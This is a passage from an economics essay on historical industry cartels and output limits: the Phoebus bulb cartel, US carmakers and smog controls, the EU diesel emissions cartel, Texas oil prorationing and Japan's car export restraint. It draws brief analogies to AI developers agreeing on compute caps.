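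Accounts differ on how large this reduction was. EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel* says bulbs had normally lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours, while Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Light Bulb Cartel* says they had lasted at least 2,500. Both rely on Krajewski. On the lower figures, a household would need one and a half to two times as many bulbs for the same hours of light. The shorter life enlarged the market that the quotas divided, so Phoebus was restricting the quality of each bulb rather than the number sold.

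A member could cheat by making a bulb that lasted longer, and some wanted to. 1000Bulbs' *The Greatest Conspiracy You've Never Heard Of*, a bulb retailer's blog post and therefore fairly weak evidence, reports that a body run by the heads of Osram supervised the 1,000-hour standard. The cartel regularly tested members' bulbs and fined manufacturers whose bulbs lasted more or less than that. It could also fine members for exceeding their sales quotas. Lifetime was much easier to police than a secret discount, since anyone could buy a rival's bulb and leave it on until it burned out.

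The members defended the limit as a trade-off that gave customers better bulbs, which were brighter and more efficient. This argument has some merit, because a hotter filament produces more light from the same electricity but burns out sooner, and for many buyers the electricity costs more than the bulb. The fines for bulbs that failed early are also consistent with a quality standard. But the trade-off doesn't explain why the cartel had to punish members for making longer-lasting bulbs. Some customers would presumably have accepted a dimmer bulb that lasted longer in a place that was hard to reach, and a competing firm could have sold them one.

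Phoebus was supposed to run until 1955 but stopped operating in 1939, when the Second World War began, according to Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel*. It lasted about fifteen years before the war ended it, even though some members wanted to make better bulbs.

### Pollution controls on American cars

By the early 1950s, research in California had identified car exhaust as a major source of smog. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The department accused them of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on this equipment from others.

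Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* describes two of the alleged delays. The first involved a connector that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. It cost the buyer $5 to $10 and appeared on all cars from the 1963 models onwards. The government claimed that the companies could have installed it a year earlier but had agreed to wait. The second involved exhaust controls for 1966 models, which the companies had called technologically impossible. According to the suit, the companies introduced these controls only because firms outside the car industry had developed similar devices.

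Congressman Phillip Burton published a more detailed version of the accusations in the Congressional Record (1971), in what he described as a confidential Justice Department memorandum. It recommended criminal charges, and it gives the prosecutors' side of a case that never went to trial. According to the memorandum, the association's board decided in 1954 to handle pollution as an industry team, on a "non-competitive basis". Engineers from each company sat on technical committees that reported to a committee of engineering vice-presidents, which reported to a board of the companies' heads. A former American Motors official testified that the arrangement covered the installation and marketing of devices as well as research.

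Smog controls added to the cost of a car and did nothing for the driver. The head of General Motors' fuels department wrote that developing exhaust controls could not be justified on a business basis, and that the company could hope for a return only if a law required them. Buyers would probably not have rewarded a company for fitting them first. The other companies had more to fear from regulators, who would see from one company's working device that the whole industry could fit one. An agreement to fit the controls at the same time removed that risk.

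The memorandum's account of how the association worked does not describe fines or inspections, and the companies may have had little need for them. In 1955 they had signed a cross-licensing agreement that shared their patents on pollution controls. This reduced the reward for getting ahead, because a company could not keep a discovery from its rivals. Through the committees, each company could also see what the others were working on. Neither arrangement could stop an outsider such as W. R. Grace, a chemical company, from developing an exhaust device. The carmakers rejected its system and used their own, but they could no longer easily claim that the task was impossible.

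The companies denied any wrongdoing. The federal government had itself encouraged them to work together on pollution, and Chrysler argued that the charges would discourage such cooperation. The association gave another reason for delay in an internal paper it prepared in 1965. The industry was not convinced that cars outside California needed exhaust controls, and it expected the controls to burden motorists with extra costs and maintenance. The problem was hard to dispute in Los Angeles County, at least, where petrol vehicles still produced 85% of air pollutants by weight in January 1967.

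The case settled in October 1969. A grand jury had investigated for eighteen months without issuing an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies refused any settlement that included an admission of liability. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emissions technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), a law reporter's summary of a later dispute. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) loosened the terms. It still prohibited agreements to delay installing devices but expressly allowed lawful joint research, and it was to expire after five years.

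No court decided whether the agreement had delayed cleaner cars. Twenty-two states and many others sued over the alleged conspiracy, but the plaintiffs conceded in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973) that they were not trying to prove any specific delay. An appeals court dismissed the suits in 1976, according to ELR. The evidence that the companies coordinated is therefore much stronger than the evidence about how much difference the coordination made. California was pressing for controls anyway, and without a requirement each company might have waited on its own.

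### Cleaner diesels in Europe

In July 2021 the European Commission found that the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had colluded over the cleaning of diesel exhaust, and the carmakers admitted it. JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021) reports that the Commission dated the collusion from 25 June 2009 to 1 October 2014.

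The technology, selective catalytic reduction, injects a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills, and exchanged sensitive information about both, so each knew that its rivals did not plan to clean much beyond the legal requirement. According to the Commission's statement in CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, the companies had the technology to do better but avoided competing to use its full potential.

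The agreement therefore never required anyone to break emissions law. The companies in effect treated the legal minimum as a maximum as well. A safety rule could also become a maximum if the firms under it agreed privately to do no more than it required.

Regular technical meetings kept the companies informed of each other's plans, much as the committees had in Detroit. The Commission's published account describes no system of fines among the members. They may not have needed one, since a company that fitted a larger tank could hardly have hidden it once the car went on sale. Daimler revealed the cartel to the Commission and escaped a fine. La Prensa Latina's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* puts Volkswagen's fine at €502 million and BMW's at about €373 million. Offers of immunity add to a cartel's difficulties, because members have to worry that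 a rival will report the agreement as well as that one will break it.

Autovista24's *Emissions-cartel manufacturers fined by European Commission* (2021) notes that all the companies acknowledged taking part and settled, though BMW first argued its case. Volkswagen objected that the Commission was treating technical cooperation as an antitrust offence for the first time, and that no customer had been harmed. The objection about novelty was largely fair. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021) calls it the Commission's first fine solely for collusion to restrict a technical development, and the Commission cut the fines by 20% because the case was new. The objection about harm is weaker, since much of the benefit of cleaner exhaust goes to people who breathe the air rather than to the car's buyer.

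Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of competition, described the case as legitimate technical cooperation that had gone wrong. Carmakers could still develop exhaust-cleaning systems together, but could not agree on how little cleaning to do. Their agreement had left exhaust dirtier than it could have been. AI developers that agreed among themselves to slow down might face antitrust claims too, even if their stated aim was to make a product safer. A government that wanted such a limit could remove much of the legal risk by imposing it itself, and could also inspect the firms and penalise those that cheated.

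## How Texas oil producers got the state to enforce quotas

In the 1930s Texas oil producers got the state to enforce limits on their output, an outside enforcement that private cartels lack. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency founded in 1891 to regulate railways, limited how much each oil well could pump. The limits held only after the governor sent in soldiers, the legislature changed state law and Congress passed an act to back it. The limits also had a justification that most cartels can't offer, because without them producers who shared an oil field destroyed part of the oil.

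### Why producers who share a field pump too fast

An oil field usually lies under many owners' land, and the oil moves underground towards whichever well lowers the pressure. Under the American rule of capture, oil belonged to whoever brought it to the surface, so a producer who left it in the ground might lose it to a neighbour. *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1984) describes the waste that resulted as producers raced to pump first. Firms drilled wells and built storage tanks that nobody needed, and fast pumping used up the underground pressure that drives oil to the surface. A federal board estimated in the 1920s that competing producers recovered only 20–25% of a field's oil, when controlled pumping could recover 85–90%.

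The lost pressure raises costs for everyone in the field, but each firm counts only its own part of the damage. Let *C* be a firm's cost per barrel, *Q* the field's total output, *s* the firm's share of it, and *c* the amount by which one more barrel raises the cost of every barrel. The firm keeps expanding until

price = *C* + *s* × *Q* × *c*.

Suppose oil sells for $1, an extra barrel costs 60 cents to pump, and pumping it adds another 60 cents to the cost of the field's other barrels. The field loses 20 cents on that barrel. A firm with 70% of the field would bear 42 cents of the added cost, more than the 40 cents it would make on the barrel, so it leaves the barrel in the ground. A firm with 1% would bear less than a cent, so it pumps the barrel. Firms here could gain from a limit even if the price stayed the same, whereas in the earlier invented market they gained because buyers paid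 more.

The most complete remedy was to let one company run the whole field and divide the profits, but firms first had to agree what each tract was worth, with little idea how much oil lay under it. By 1947 they had fully adopted this arrangement in only 12 of some 3,000 American fields. Prorationing, which leaves every firm in place and gives each a quota, was easier to agree on, but Libecap and Wiggins found that its success in five large fields in Texas and Oklahoma still depended on how concentrated ownership was. They measured concentration by converting the actual mix of firms into an equivalent number of equal-sized firms. Yates had six firms, but one owned 71% of the wells, so the field counts as having 1.9 equal-sized firms.

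| Field | Equivalent number of equal firms | What held output down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yates | 1.9 | A private agreement, reached within two months |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | A private agreement at first, then state rules |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | State rules |
| Seminole | 14.0 | State rules |
| East Texas | 64.6 | Troops in 1931, federal controls in 1933 |

Five fields are a small sample, but drilling costs and field size each explain the results less well. Yates and East Texas were both cheap to drill but had opposite outcomes.

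### East Texas breaks the price

In October 1930 a prospector named "Dad" Joiner struck oil in East Texas, in what turned out to be the largest field yet discovered. The field was shallow, and the land was split among so many owners that small firms could easily start drilling. The price of oil fell from $1.10 a barrel to 10 cents, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Railroad Commission Milestones*. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission's *The Oil Wars* reports that the price had touched two cents by August 1931, while production cost about 80 cents. Producers kept extracting oil because they had already paid for their wells, and oil from a new field flows up under its own pressure at almost no further cost.

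Governor Ross Sterling, a former president of Humble, a large oil company, proposed a voluntary limit on output with special treatment for small operators. The plan never got started. The Railroad Commission then issued a similar compulsory order, but a federal court ruled in *MacMillan v. Railroad Commission* that Texas law allowed the agency only to prevent physical waste, not to prop up the price. In August the legislature strengthened the agency's powers against physical waste but still forbade it to match production to market demand.

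### Soldiers, courts and Congress

Three days after the legislature acted, 1,200 producers met in Tyler and voted unanimously to ask Sterling for martial law. He sent 1,100 National Guard soldiers, who shut down the whole field. When it reopened in September, the Railroad Commission allowed 400,000 barrels a day in total and 225 from any one well. The price rose almost overnight from two cents to 85, which made it more profitable to exceed the limit. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission reports that operators smuggled oil pumped above the quota, known as "hot oil", and that many inspectors took bribes to ignore it.

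In February 1932 a federal judge overturned Sterling's use of martial law, and the Supreme Court later agreed. Injunctions that year blocked all 19 of the Railroad Commission's prorationing orders. As prices fell again, support for quotas grew in the field, and in June 90% of East Texas operators signed a request to bring them back. The state also had a stake, since more than half its income came from petroleum taxes. In November the legislature passed the Market Demand Act, which finally allowed the Railroad Commission to limit output to what the market would take. Large companies and independents both supported it.

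Even the Act did not stop the hot oil. East Texas output peaked six months later, in May 1933, at 1.07 million barrels a day. Texas had no power over oil that had left the state, so later that year the federal government banned interstate shipments of hot oil under its industrial recovery programme. In January 1935, in *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, the Supreme Court struck down the ban because Congress had given the president no standard for deciding whether to impose it.

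Congress replaced the ban within two months. The Connally Hot Oil Act of February 1935 prohibits shipping contraband oil to another state. The U.S. Code defines contraband oil as petroleum produced above a state's limit. Companies had to apply for permission to ship from a federal board in Kilgore, in the middle of the field. The board also helped the state inspect wells and identify violators, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Geologic Survey*. A producer could still pump too much at night, but would have trouble selling the oil outside Texas.

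*Interstate Shipment of Petroleum and Its Products*, a Senate Finance Committee report on making the Act permanent, explains that the federal government set no quotas itself and simply supported the limits of five states, which produced 73% of the country's oil. Producing states also signed an interstate compact in 1935, which stated that its purpose was not to fix prices. According to Libecap's *The Political Economy of Crude Oil Cartelization in the United States, 1933–1972* (1989), the compact avoided the subject of prices because the states feared federal antitrust law and because Texas feared that formal rules would put the compact in charge of Texan production.

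### How a well got its allowance

The states also coordinated through the US Bureau of Mines, which forecast national demand for oil each month and divided it among them. The Railroad Commission started with an estimate of demand and subtracted the supply it did not control, such as imports. According to WellWiki's *Railroad Commission of Texas*, it divided the rest among fields, and then among wells. No well could exceed its maximum efficient rate, the fastest rate that would not damage the field.

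World Oil's *Railroad Commission can help to solve overproduction in tandem with other entities* explains that each well had a full allowance based on its depth, which stood in for the owner's costs. Each month, the Railroad Commission announced what percentage of this allowance wells could produce. In 1965 the figure was 29% in Texas, 33% in Louisiana and 27% in Oklahoma, according to *State Non-Utility Regulation of Natural Gas Production, Transportation and Marketing*, which describes the similarity as a sign of collusion between the states. At 29%, a Texas well with a full allowance of 100 barrels a day could produce 870 barrels in a 30-day month instead of 3,000. The Commission expressed this as about nine days of production.

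Texas law exempted marginal wells, which produced little, so every cut fell on the other wells. Suppose the state total is 1,000 barrels and exempt wells supply 400. Cutting the total by 10% then reduces the other wells' output from 600 barrels to 500, or by 17%.

### What small producers got for their support

Large firms generally wanted quotas and small firms resisted them. When 20 operators voted on drilling limits in the Seminole field in 1927, the 16 in favour owned 73% of the wells, while three of the four opponents had two wells between them. In East Texas, Libecap and Wiggins identified more than 50 firms that broke the rules or challenged them in court between 1931 and 1933, only one of which was among the 24 largest in the field. Seven firms in one lawsuit held just 94 acres but pumped about 500 barrels an acre each day, against a field average of 10, and most of that oil had drained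 from under their neighbours' land. Humble and Gulf, the two largest firms in East Texas, paid more for oil from producers who kept to their quotas and refused to buy "hot oil" pumped above quota.

This seems to conflict with the petitions of 1931 and 1932, which had so many signatories that most must have been small operators. But a petition is easy to sign, and a firm could want everyone else's output limited while exceeding its own quota, as members of private cartels often do. Most small firms may also have complied, with a minority responsible for most of the production above quota.

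The large firms needed the support of the small ones, which held 85% of the leases in East Texas and had public sympathy in a state suspicious of big companies. In the legislature, four of the large firms offered to support any prorationing bill, whatever its quota rule. Small firms could accept a quota for each well, because they could get a larger share by drilling more wells. A quota based on acreage would have ended their gains from drainage, and one based on past output would have fixed their share. *The Power Years*, from the Texas State Library and Archives Commission, adds that the Railroad Commission won small producers over by granting many exceptions to its well-spacing rules.

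The drilling that followed made the concession expensive. Firms in East Texas sank about 110 wells a week, and the Railroad Commission had to keep lowering the quota to limit total output, from 225 barrels a day per well in September 1931 to 37 in December 1932. State law guaranteed 40 barrels a day to wells that needed pumps, so owners spent $3,500 a well on pumps for oil that would have come up without them. A congressional committee later reported that the rules had contributed to the drilling of 23,000 unnecessary wells in East Texas, at $26,000 each. That comes to about $600 million. Engineers testified that 3,000 wells could have drained the field.

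The economist Morris Adelman estimated in 1964 that prorationing raised US production costs by $4 billion a year. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *Political Constraints on Government Cartelization*, conclude that Texas, by favouring high-cost producers, reduced the total profit of the cartel its quotas supported. The large firms presumably accepted this because the alternative was a return to the uncontrolled pumping of 1931.

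The exemptions were also hard to withdraw. In 1961 the Texas Supreme Court rejected a quota formula that gave very small tracts in one gas field far more than their share. But according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *History of the Railroad Commission 1960-1979*, the court left a similar formula in place in 1964 in another field, where owners had spent large sums relying on it.

### Saving oil and raising its price

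Prorationing did conserve oil. The Railroad Commission's first order, for the Hendrick field in 1928, extended the field's life by an estimated 20–50%, according to the Texas State Library and Archives Commission. Libecap and Wiggins cite a comparison of 20 fields in four states. Fifteen years after discovery, fields found before regulation were producing 8.6% of their peak output on average, compared with 73.9% for fields found after it. This comparison somewhat overstates the quotas' benefit, because a limit also lowers the peak.

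Industry sources in the late 1940s claimed that the rules of four states prevented 100,000 unnecessary wells and saved about $10 billion a year. They were comparing prorationing with unregulated production, whereas Adelman compared it with an efficiently run field, so both his figure and theirs could be right.

The quotas also kept prices up, and conservation cannot explain all of the restriction. Wells that stay within their maximum efficient rate do not damage a field, yet the Railroad Commission usually held them well below that rate. The Commission could argue that when there was more oil than buyers wanted, a common percentage gave small producers fair access to the market, but a cartel also divides a restricted total this way. Libecap calls the system a government-sponsored cartel and finds that it raised and stabilised prices more than earlier private efforts had.

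### Imports and the end of the quotas

A state limit raises the price for every producer, including those it does not cover. In the late 1930s, new discoveries in Illinois added to supply outside the quotas. Fear of federal intervention helped persuade Illinois firms to support stricter state rules. The states could not use that threat against foreign producers, who could sell at the price that Texas's limits supported. Unregulated AI developers abroad might similarly benefit from a cap on compute growth.

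Crude oil imports rose from 2% of US production in 1937 to 11% in 1955. The Railroad Commission subtracted imports before it set the Texas total, so foreign oil reduced how much Texan wells were allowed to pump. The small-producer exemptions made this worse by raising the cost of Texan oil. State agencies, led by the Railroad Commission, lobbied Congress for import controls, and mandatory federal limits began in 1959. Refiners received import tickets and could sell any they did not use. World Oil notes that a ticket was worth the difference between the price of US crude and cheaper Middle Eastern crude, so part of the quota rent went to refiners rather than producers.

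The import limits protected the quotas from cheap oil, but they did not keep them binding once demand caught up with what Texan wells could produce. In March 1972 the Railroad Commission let most Texan wells produce 100% of their allowance in April, but it excluded the old East Texas field from the increase. In 1976 it cut the figure to 99%, a reduction of only 7,500 barrels a day, mainly to press the federal government to encourage conservation and drilling.

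The commission still had the legal power to restrict output. When the pandemic sharply reduced demand in 2020, two producers asked for a 20% cut, and one of the three commissioners, Ryan Sitton, drafted an order for it. Baker McKenzie (2020) estimates the cut at about a million barrels a day and says Sitton made it conditional on action outside Texas, where producers could otherwise have taken Texas's customers. Hart Energy reports that the other two commissioners voted to dismiss the proposal. The state's largest oil trade association, TXOGA (2020), had opposed it and urged the commissioners to focus on recovery, "not on creating a cartel".

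## Who profited from limits on Japanese car exports

Texas oil producers needed Washington to limit imports of foreign oil. American carmakers had similar trouble with small Japanese cars in the late 1970s, but in that case Japan's own government limited the exports. From April 1981 to March 1994 it maintained a voluntary export restraint, a limit that a country places on its own exports to another, usually under threat of harsher barriers. The restraint was meant to give American carmakers time to recover, but it probably also raised Japanese carmakers' profits.

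### How Japan came to limit its own exports

The United Auto Workers (UAW), the American car workers' union, was the first to ask for limits on Japanese car exports. *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017) reports that the union sent an official to Japan in March 1974, when high petrol prices were turning buyers towards small cars, to propose holding exports at their average for the previous three years. The Japanese replied that petrol prices were to blame, and their exports to the United States grew from 0.68 million cars that year to 1.82 million in 1980. In the first half of 1980, imports from all countries made up 27% of the American market, and the Congressional Research Service (1980) reported record profits for foreign carmakers, particularly the Japanese.

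That summer the UAW and Ford petitioned the US International Trade Commission, which decides whether imports have injured an industry. Nelson (1996), in *The Political Economy of U.S. Automobile Protection*, explains why the other two large carmakers stayed out. Chrysler had just secured $1.5 billion in federal loan guarantees and did not want to oppose President Carter, who was against import limits. General Motors planned to import small cars from Japan and sell them under its own name. In November the commissioners rejected the petitions three to two. They found that the recession had hurt the industry more than imports had, and that the shift to small cars had hurt it at least as much as imports.

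The industry's supporters then turned to Congress, where a Senate bill proposed cutting Japanese imports to their 1978–79 average, about 1.48 million cars by Japan's export figures. The new Reagan administration said it favored free trade and wanted Japan to act on its own. Nelson describes an awkward period when the Japanese government offered to restrict exports if the administration named an acceptable figure, which it would not do. Japanese carmakers had reason to want a public American commitment, because limiting exports without one might expose them to antitrust prosecution. In spring 1981, Japan announced a limit of 1.68 million cars for the year starting in April, 7.7% below the previous level. The UAW's president complained that the limit was too high to have much effect.

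Japan planned the restraint for three years and promised to raise the second year's limit by 16.5% of any growth in the American market. The market shrank, so the limit stayed the same.

| Year from April | Limit (millions) | Exports, calendar year (millions) | Built in the US by Japanese firms, calendar year (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | 1.68 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 1982 | 1.68 | 1.69 | 0.002 |
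| 1983 | 1.68 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| 1984 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 0.14 |
| 1985 | 2.30 | 2.22 | 0.25 |
| 1986 | 2.30 | 2.35 | 0.51 |
| 1987 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 0.63 |
| 1988 | 2.30 | 2.05 | 0.79 |
| 1989 | 2.30 | 1.94 | 1.13 |
| 1990 | 2.30 | 1.88 | 1.32 |
| 1991 | 2.30 | 1.76 | 1.36 |
| 1992 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.42 |
| 1993 | 1.65 | 1.45 | 1.54 |

General Motors, Ford and Chrysler together lost more than $4 billion in 1980 and made $6.3 billion in 1983, so some Japanese firms hoped the restraint would end on time. However, Congress was still threatening harsher restrictions. In December 1982 the House of Representatives had voted 215 to 188 for a bill requiring any company that sold 500,000 cars a year in the United States to produce 90% of their content locally from 1985. The bill died in the Senate, but Japan agreed to a third year of restraint at 1.68 million cars and a fourth at 1.85 million.

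In March 1985 Reagan announced that the United States was no longer asking Japan to restrain its car exports. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) kept a limit anyway, but raised it to 2.3 million cars. Atsumi attributes this to fear of further trade disputes but thinks the full explanation needs more study. Nelson finds the decision unsurprising, given that the restraint had transferred about $2 billion to Japanese producers. Both motives favored keeping a limit, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered more.

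### Dividing the total among Japanese firms

MITI gave each carmaker a share of the total and required monthly reports of its exports. It based the shares at least loosely on existing market shares, according to *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* (Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes, 1999). This favoured firms that were already large in the American market, above all Toyota and Nissan, which had sold 582,000 and 517,000 cars there in 1980. A newcomer such as Suzuki had almost no past sales to support a claim.

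Honda, the third-largest, sold 375,000 cars in 1980. Its American sales rose by about 138,000 between 1981 and 1984, while Toyota's fell slightly. Most of Honda's growth probably came from the American factory it opened in 1982, since Japanese firms built about 139,000 cars in the United States in 1984.

Tying shares to sales also affected how many cars the firms shipped. If next year's quota depends on this year's sales, a firm that ships too little may lose part of its quota for good. Levinsohn and colleagues suggest that some firms may therefore have filled their allocations during the recession of the early 1980s, despite weak demand, to protect their claims for better years. This would have lowered prices for a time, whereas output restrictions normally raise them. A regulator can avoid this by basing shares on sales from a year that has already passed.

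### Why both sides could gain

The Japanese exporters held the right to sell the scarce cars, so they kept the quota rent, the extra money buyers paid because of the limits. A tariff could have raised prices by the same amount and sent that money to the US Treasury.

William Brock, the US Trade Representative who had negotiated the restraint, broadly accepted this argument for tariffs. He told senators in June 1984 that he intensely disliked quotas and that the Japanese had probably made more money from the restraint than the Americans had (Senate Finance Committee, *State of the U.S. Automobile Industry*, 1984). But a tariff would also have had to apply to British, Italian and German cars. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the world trade treaty, did not let a country raise tariffs on its own, and Crandall (1987) describes agreements with single countries as a substitute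 for the tariff increases that GATT ruled out.

The American carmakers gained because the limit took customers away from their rivals, and perhaps also because it made those rivals compete less aggressively. Kala Krishna's *Trade Restrictions as Facilitating Practices* (1989) explains this second effect and shows that a limit can raise the profits of both foreign and domestic firms even if it is no lower than what the foreign firm already sells.

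A simplified version with one American and one Japanese firm shows how. Each firm spends 10 to make a car, and the number of cars it sells is 94 minus three times its own price plus twice its rival's price. The American firm sets its price first, and the Japanese firm then picks the price that earns it the most profit. With no limit, the Japanese firm sells 66 cars. Now suppose the Japanese government forbids the firm to sell more than 66.

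| | No limit | Japanese firm limited to 66 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American firm | price 34, sells 56, profit 1,344 | price 38.80, sells 48, profit 1,382 |
| Japanese firm | price 32, sells 66, profit 1,452 | price 35.20, sells 66, profit 1,663 |

Without the limit, the Japanese firm raises its price by only 1 whenever the American firm raises its own by 3, because it prefers to take some of the American firm's customers rather than charge more. Under the limit, it has no spare cars to sell them, so it raises its price by 2 instead. The American firm then loses fewer customers when it raises its price, so it charges more than it would without the limit.

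In this example, the Japanese firm gains much more than the American one, which makes fewer cars than before. Krishna also finds that domestic output may fall, even though a union had sought the policy to protect jobs. A tariff that cut imports by the same amount would leave the Japanese firm free to take customers from an American firm that raised its price. Krishna shows that the foreign firm would prefer the restraint to such a tariff even if the government refunded it all the tariff revenue.

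The effect depends on buyers seeing the two products as alternatives. A follow-up paper, *What Do Voluntary Export Restraints Do?*, finds that the same limit has no effect if the products are complements, as cars and tyres are. AI developers' models are mostly alternatives, so a cap on compute growth might reduce competition among them even if it were set at the growth each developer had already planned.

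### The move to costlier models

The restraint limited the number of cars, so a small basic model used up as much of a firm's quota as a large, well-equipped one. Suppose Japan can ship one car that sells for $5,000 and another for $10,000. A 25% tariff raises the prices to $6,250 and $12,500, so the better car still costs twice as much. If the right to ship a car under the quota is instead worth $1,000, the prices become $6,000 and $11,000, and the better car costs only 1.83 times as much. Buyers then have a reason to choose more expensive models, and exporters have a reason to send them.

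*Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra, 1988) compares Japanese cars and compact trucks from 1979 to 1985, when the cars came under the restraint and the trucks faced a 25% tariff. Feenstra found that the cars improved substantially, while the evidence for trucks was ambiguous, which is roughly what the theory predicts. Atsumi reports that the same manufacturers began shipping larger, more powerful models, and that this contributed to the rise in Japanese car prices.

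Buyers therefore got new features for part of the extra money they paid, but those features were worth less to them than they would have been before the limits. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* estimates this loss at between a quarter and a third of the value of the upgrading. If a car's new features would have been worth $600 to its buyers before the limits, about $150 to $200 of that was lost.

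### What the restraint cost, and when

Feenstra's 1988 paper estimates the welfare cost of the restraint at more than $1,000 for every imported car in 1983 and 1984. His later study of the mid-1980s, which Atsumi summarises, estimates that $2.2–7.9 billion in rents went abroad, while the deadweight loss to the American economy (harm to buyers that benefits no one else) was $0.2–1.2 billion. By these estimates, the United States lost far more by letting Japan keep the rents than through deadweight loss.

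Levinsohn, Berry and Pakes used a more detailed model, estimated from 2,217 observations of cars sold between 1971 and 1990. They first worked out how buyers weighed price against size, power and running costs, allowing tastes to vary from person to person. This indicates how many customers a model would lose if its price went up, and so how large a markup its maker should choose. For a firm with only one model, the price is then

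price = *C* + *m* + *t*,

where *C* is the cost of making one more car, *m* is the ordinary markup and *t* is whatever the restraint adds. A tax of *t* on each Japanese car would have produced the same price. The three economists estimated *t* for each year and then used the model to calculate what would have happened without the restraint.

Rysman (2009), in *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization*, reproduces their yearly figures. The restraint added almost nothing to prices in 1981, 1982 and 1983. It added about $400 a car in 1984 and $360 in 1985, but both estimates are too imprecise to rule out zero. The estimate rises to $675 in 1986 and $1,558 in 1987, and is $1,063 in 1990. A tax of $1,558 on each of the 2.38 million vehicles that Japan shipped in 1987 would have raised $3.7 billion.

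Atsumi reports that, over the whole period to 1990, they found the restraint raised American carmakers' profits by about $10 billion but left the United States about $3 billion worse off overall, because buyers lost more than the carmakers gained. In Rysman's summary, buyers lost about $13 billion, prices rose substantially for Japanese cars and only a little for American ones, Japanese profits also rose, and the restraint in effect gave the industry a collusive outcome. A tariff in its place would have improved American welfare by about $8.3 billion. All these totals are very uncertain, with standard errors of about $7 billion for the profits, $7.5 billion for the overall loss and $8.3 billion for the gain from a tariff. Even the finding that the United States lost overall is therefore not firmly established.

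Any estimate depends heavily on the years in which the limit was binding, meaning that Japan would have sold more cars without it. One study that Atsumi reviews estimated that the limit cost the United States more than $4 billion in 1982 and saved 22,358 jobs, or about $180,000 a job. It attributed $1.5 billion of that cost to European carmakers, which had raised their American prices although no limit applied to them. But if the limit had no effect on prices in 1982, as Levinsohn and colleagues found, it cannot have caused most of that cost. Nelson also concludes that the limit was not binding in its first two years. Ford agreed in its 1984 testimony, although it was arguing for the limit to continue.

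The shipping figures alone don't show whether the limit was binding. In the first two years Japan's shipments came within about 1,300 vehicles of the full limit, which also covered utility vehicles and Puerto Rico. This suggests that the limit was binding, but firms may have been building up stocks in America or protecting their future shares. From 1987 Japan shipped less than it was allowed to, yet the estimated price effects are largest in those years. One possible explanation is that the limit applied firm by firm, so a popular brand could run out of quota while others had some to spare. Another is that *t* captures anything that made Japanese imports unusually expensive in a given year. The yen rose sharply after 1985, but exchange rates have almost no effect on costs in the model, which is hard to believe. The later estimates of the restraint's effect may therefore include some of the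 effect of the stronger yen.

Pinelopi Goldberg reached different conclusions with a model based on surveys of household spending. In Atsumi's account of her 1994 study, the restraint increased American carmakers' sales in 1983, 1984 and 1987, so it was already having an effect in a year for which Levinsohn and colleagues found none. She agrees that it affected prices significantly, but finds only a modest effect on American production and jobs. Some buyers chose German cars instead, and some poorer households gave up on buying a new car.

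### General Motors breaks with Ford and Chrysler

The restraint was due to expire in March 1985, and American carmakers were by then highly profitable. At the June 1984 hearing, Chrysler and Ford asked for it to continue. General Motors said it had always viewed the restraint as temporary, and argued that American companies needed to trade freely and work with foreign partners.

General Motors gave up trying to design a small car for the 1984 model year because it could not match the price of imports. It estimated the Japanese cost advantage at $1,500 to $2,000 a car. It was working on a new range of small cars, later sold as Saturn, but had set no deadline, and in the meantime it planned to import cars from Isuzu and Suzuki in Japan and Daewoo in South Korea. Levinsohn and colleagues interpreted the limit as including Japanese cars sold under an American name. Nelson reports that General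 Motors lobbied hard for a higher limit so that it could import more Isuzus and Suzukis, while Chrysler lobbied to keep the original one.

Chrysler planned to spend $600 million on a new small car built in America, but told the senators that without the restraint it would have to follow General Motors and move small-car production abroad. It also predicted that Japan would sell 3 million cars a year in the United States by 1986. Ford said it preferred to build in America, and asked the government either to support the restraint or to encourage foreign firms to open American factories.

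General Motors, unlike Ford and Chrysler, was counting on additional imports to fill a gap in its own range, so the limit restricted its supply as well as its rivals'. It had stayed out of the 1980 petition for much the same reason, when its business was in far worse shape. Its position matched its import plans in both bad years and good ones, which suggests that those plans were a large part of the reason. Having a Japanese partner does not by itself explain the split, because Chrysler had been importing Mitsubishi cars since 1978 and Ford had imported from Mazda.

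The companies' profits also made the restraint harder to defend. News of large executive bonuses in 1984 caused resentment. Chrysler offered to freeze the prices of its American-built small cars and hold back bonuses if the government acted on the exchange rate and Japanese tax advantages. The administration let its request to Japan lapse in March 1985.

### Factories inside the limit

Cars that Japanese firms built in America did not count towards the limit, at least on the same reading of the rules. Nissan began building light trucks there in 1983 and cars in 1985. Toyota started through a joint venture with General Motors, and Mazda, Mitsubishi, Subaru and Isuzu had all followed by the end of 1989. Some of the new factories also made cars for American companies. Mazda's produced Fords, and Chrysler owned half of Mitsubishi's.

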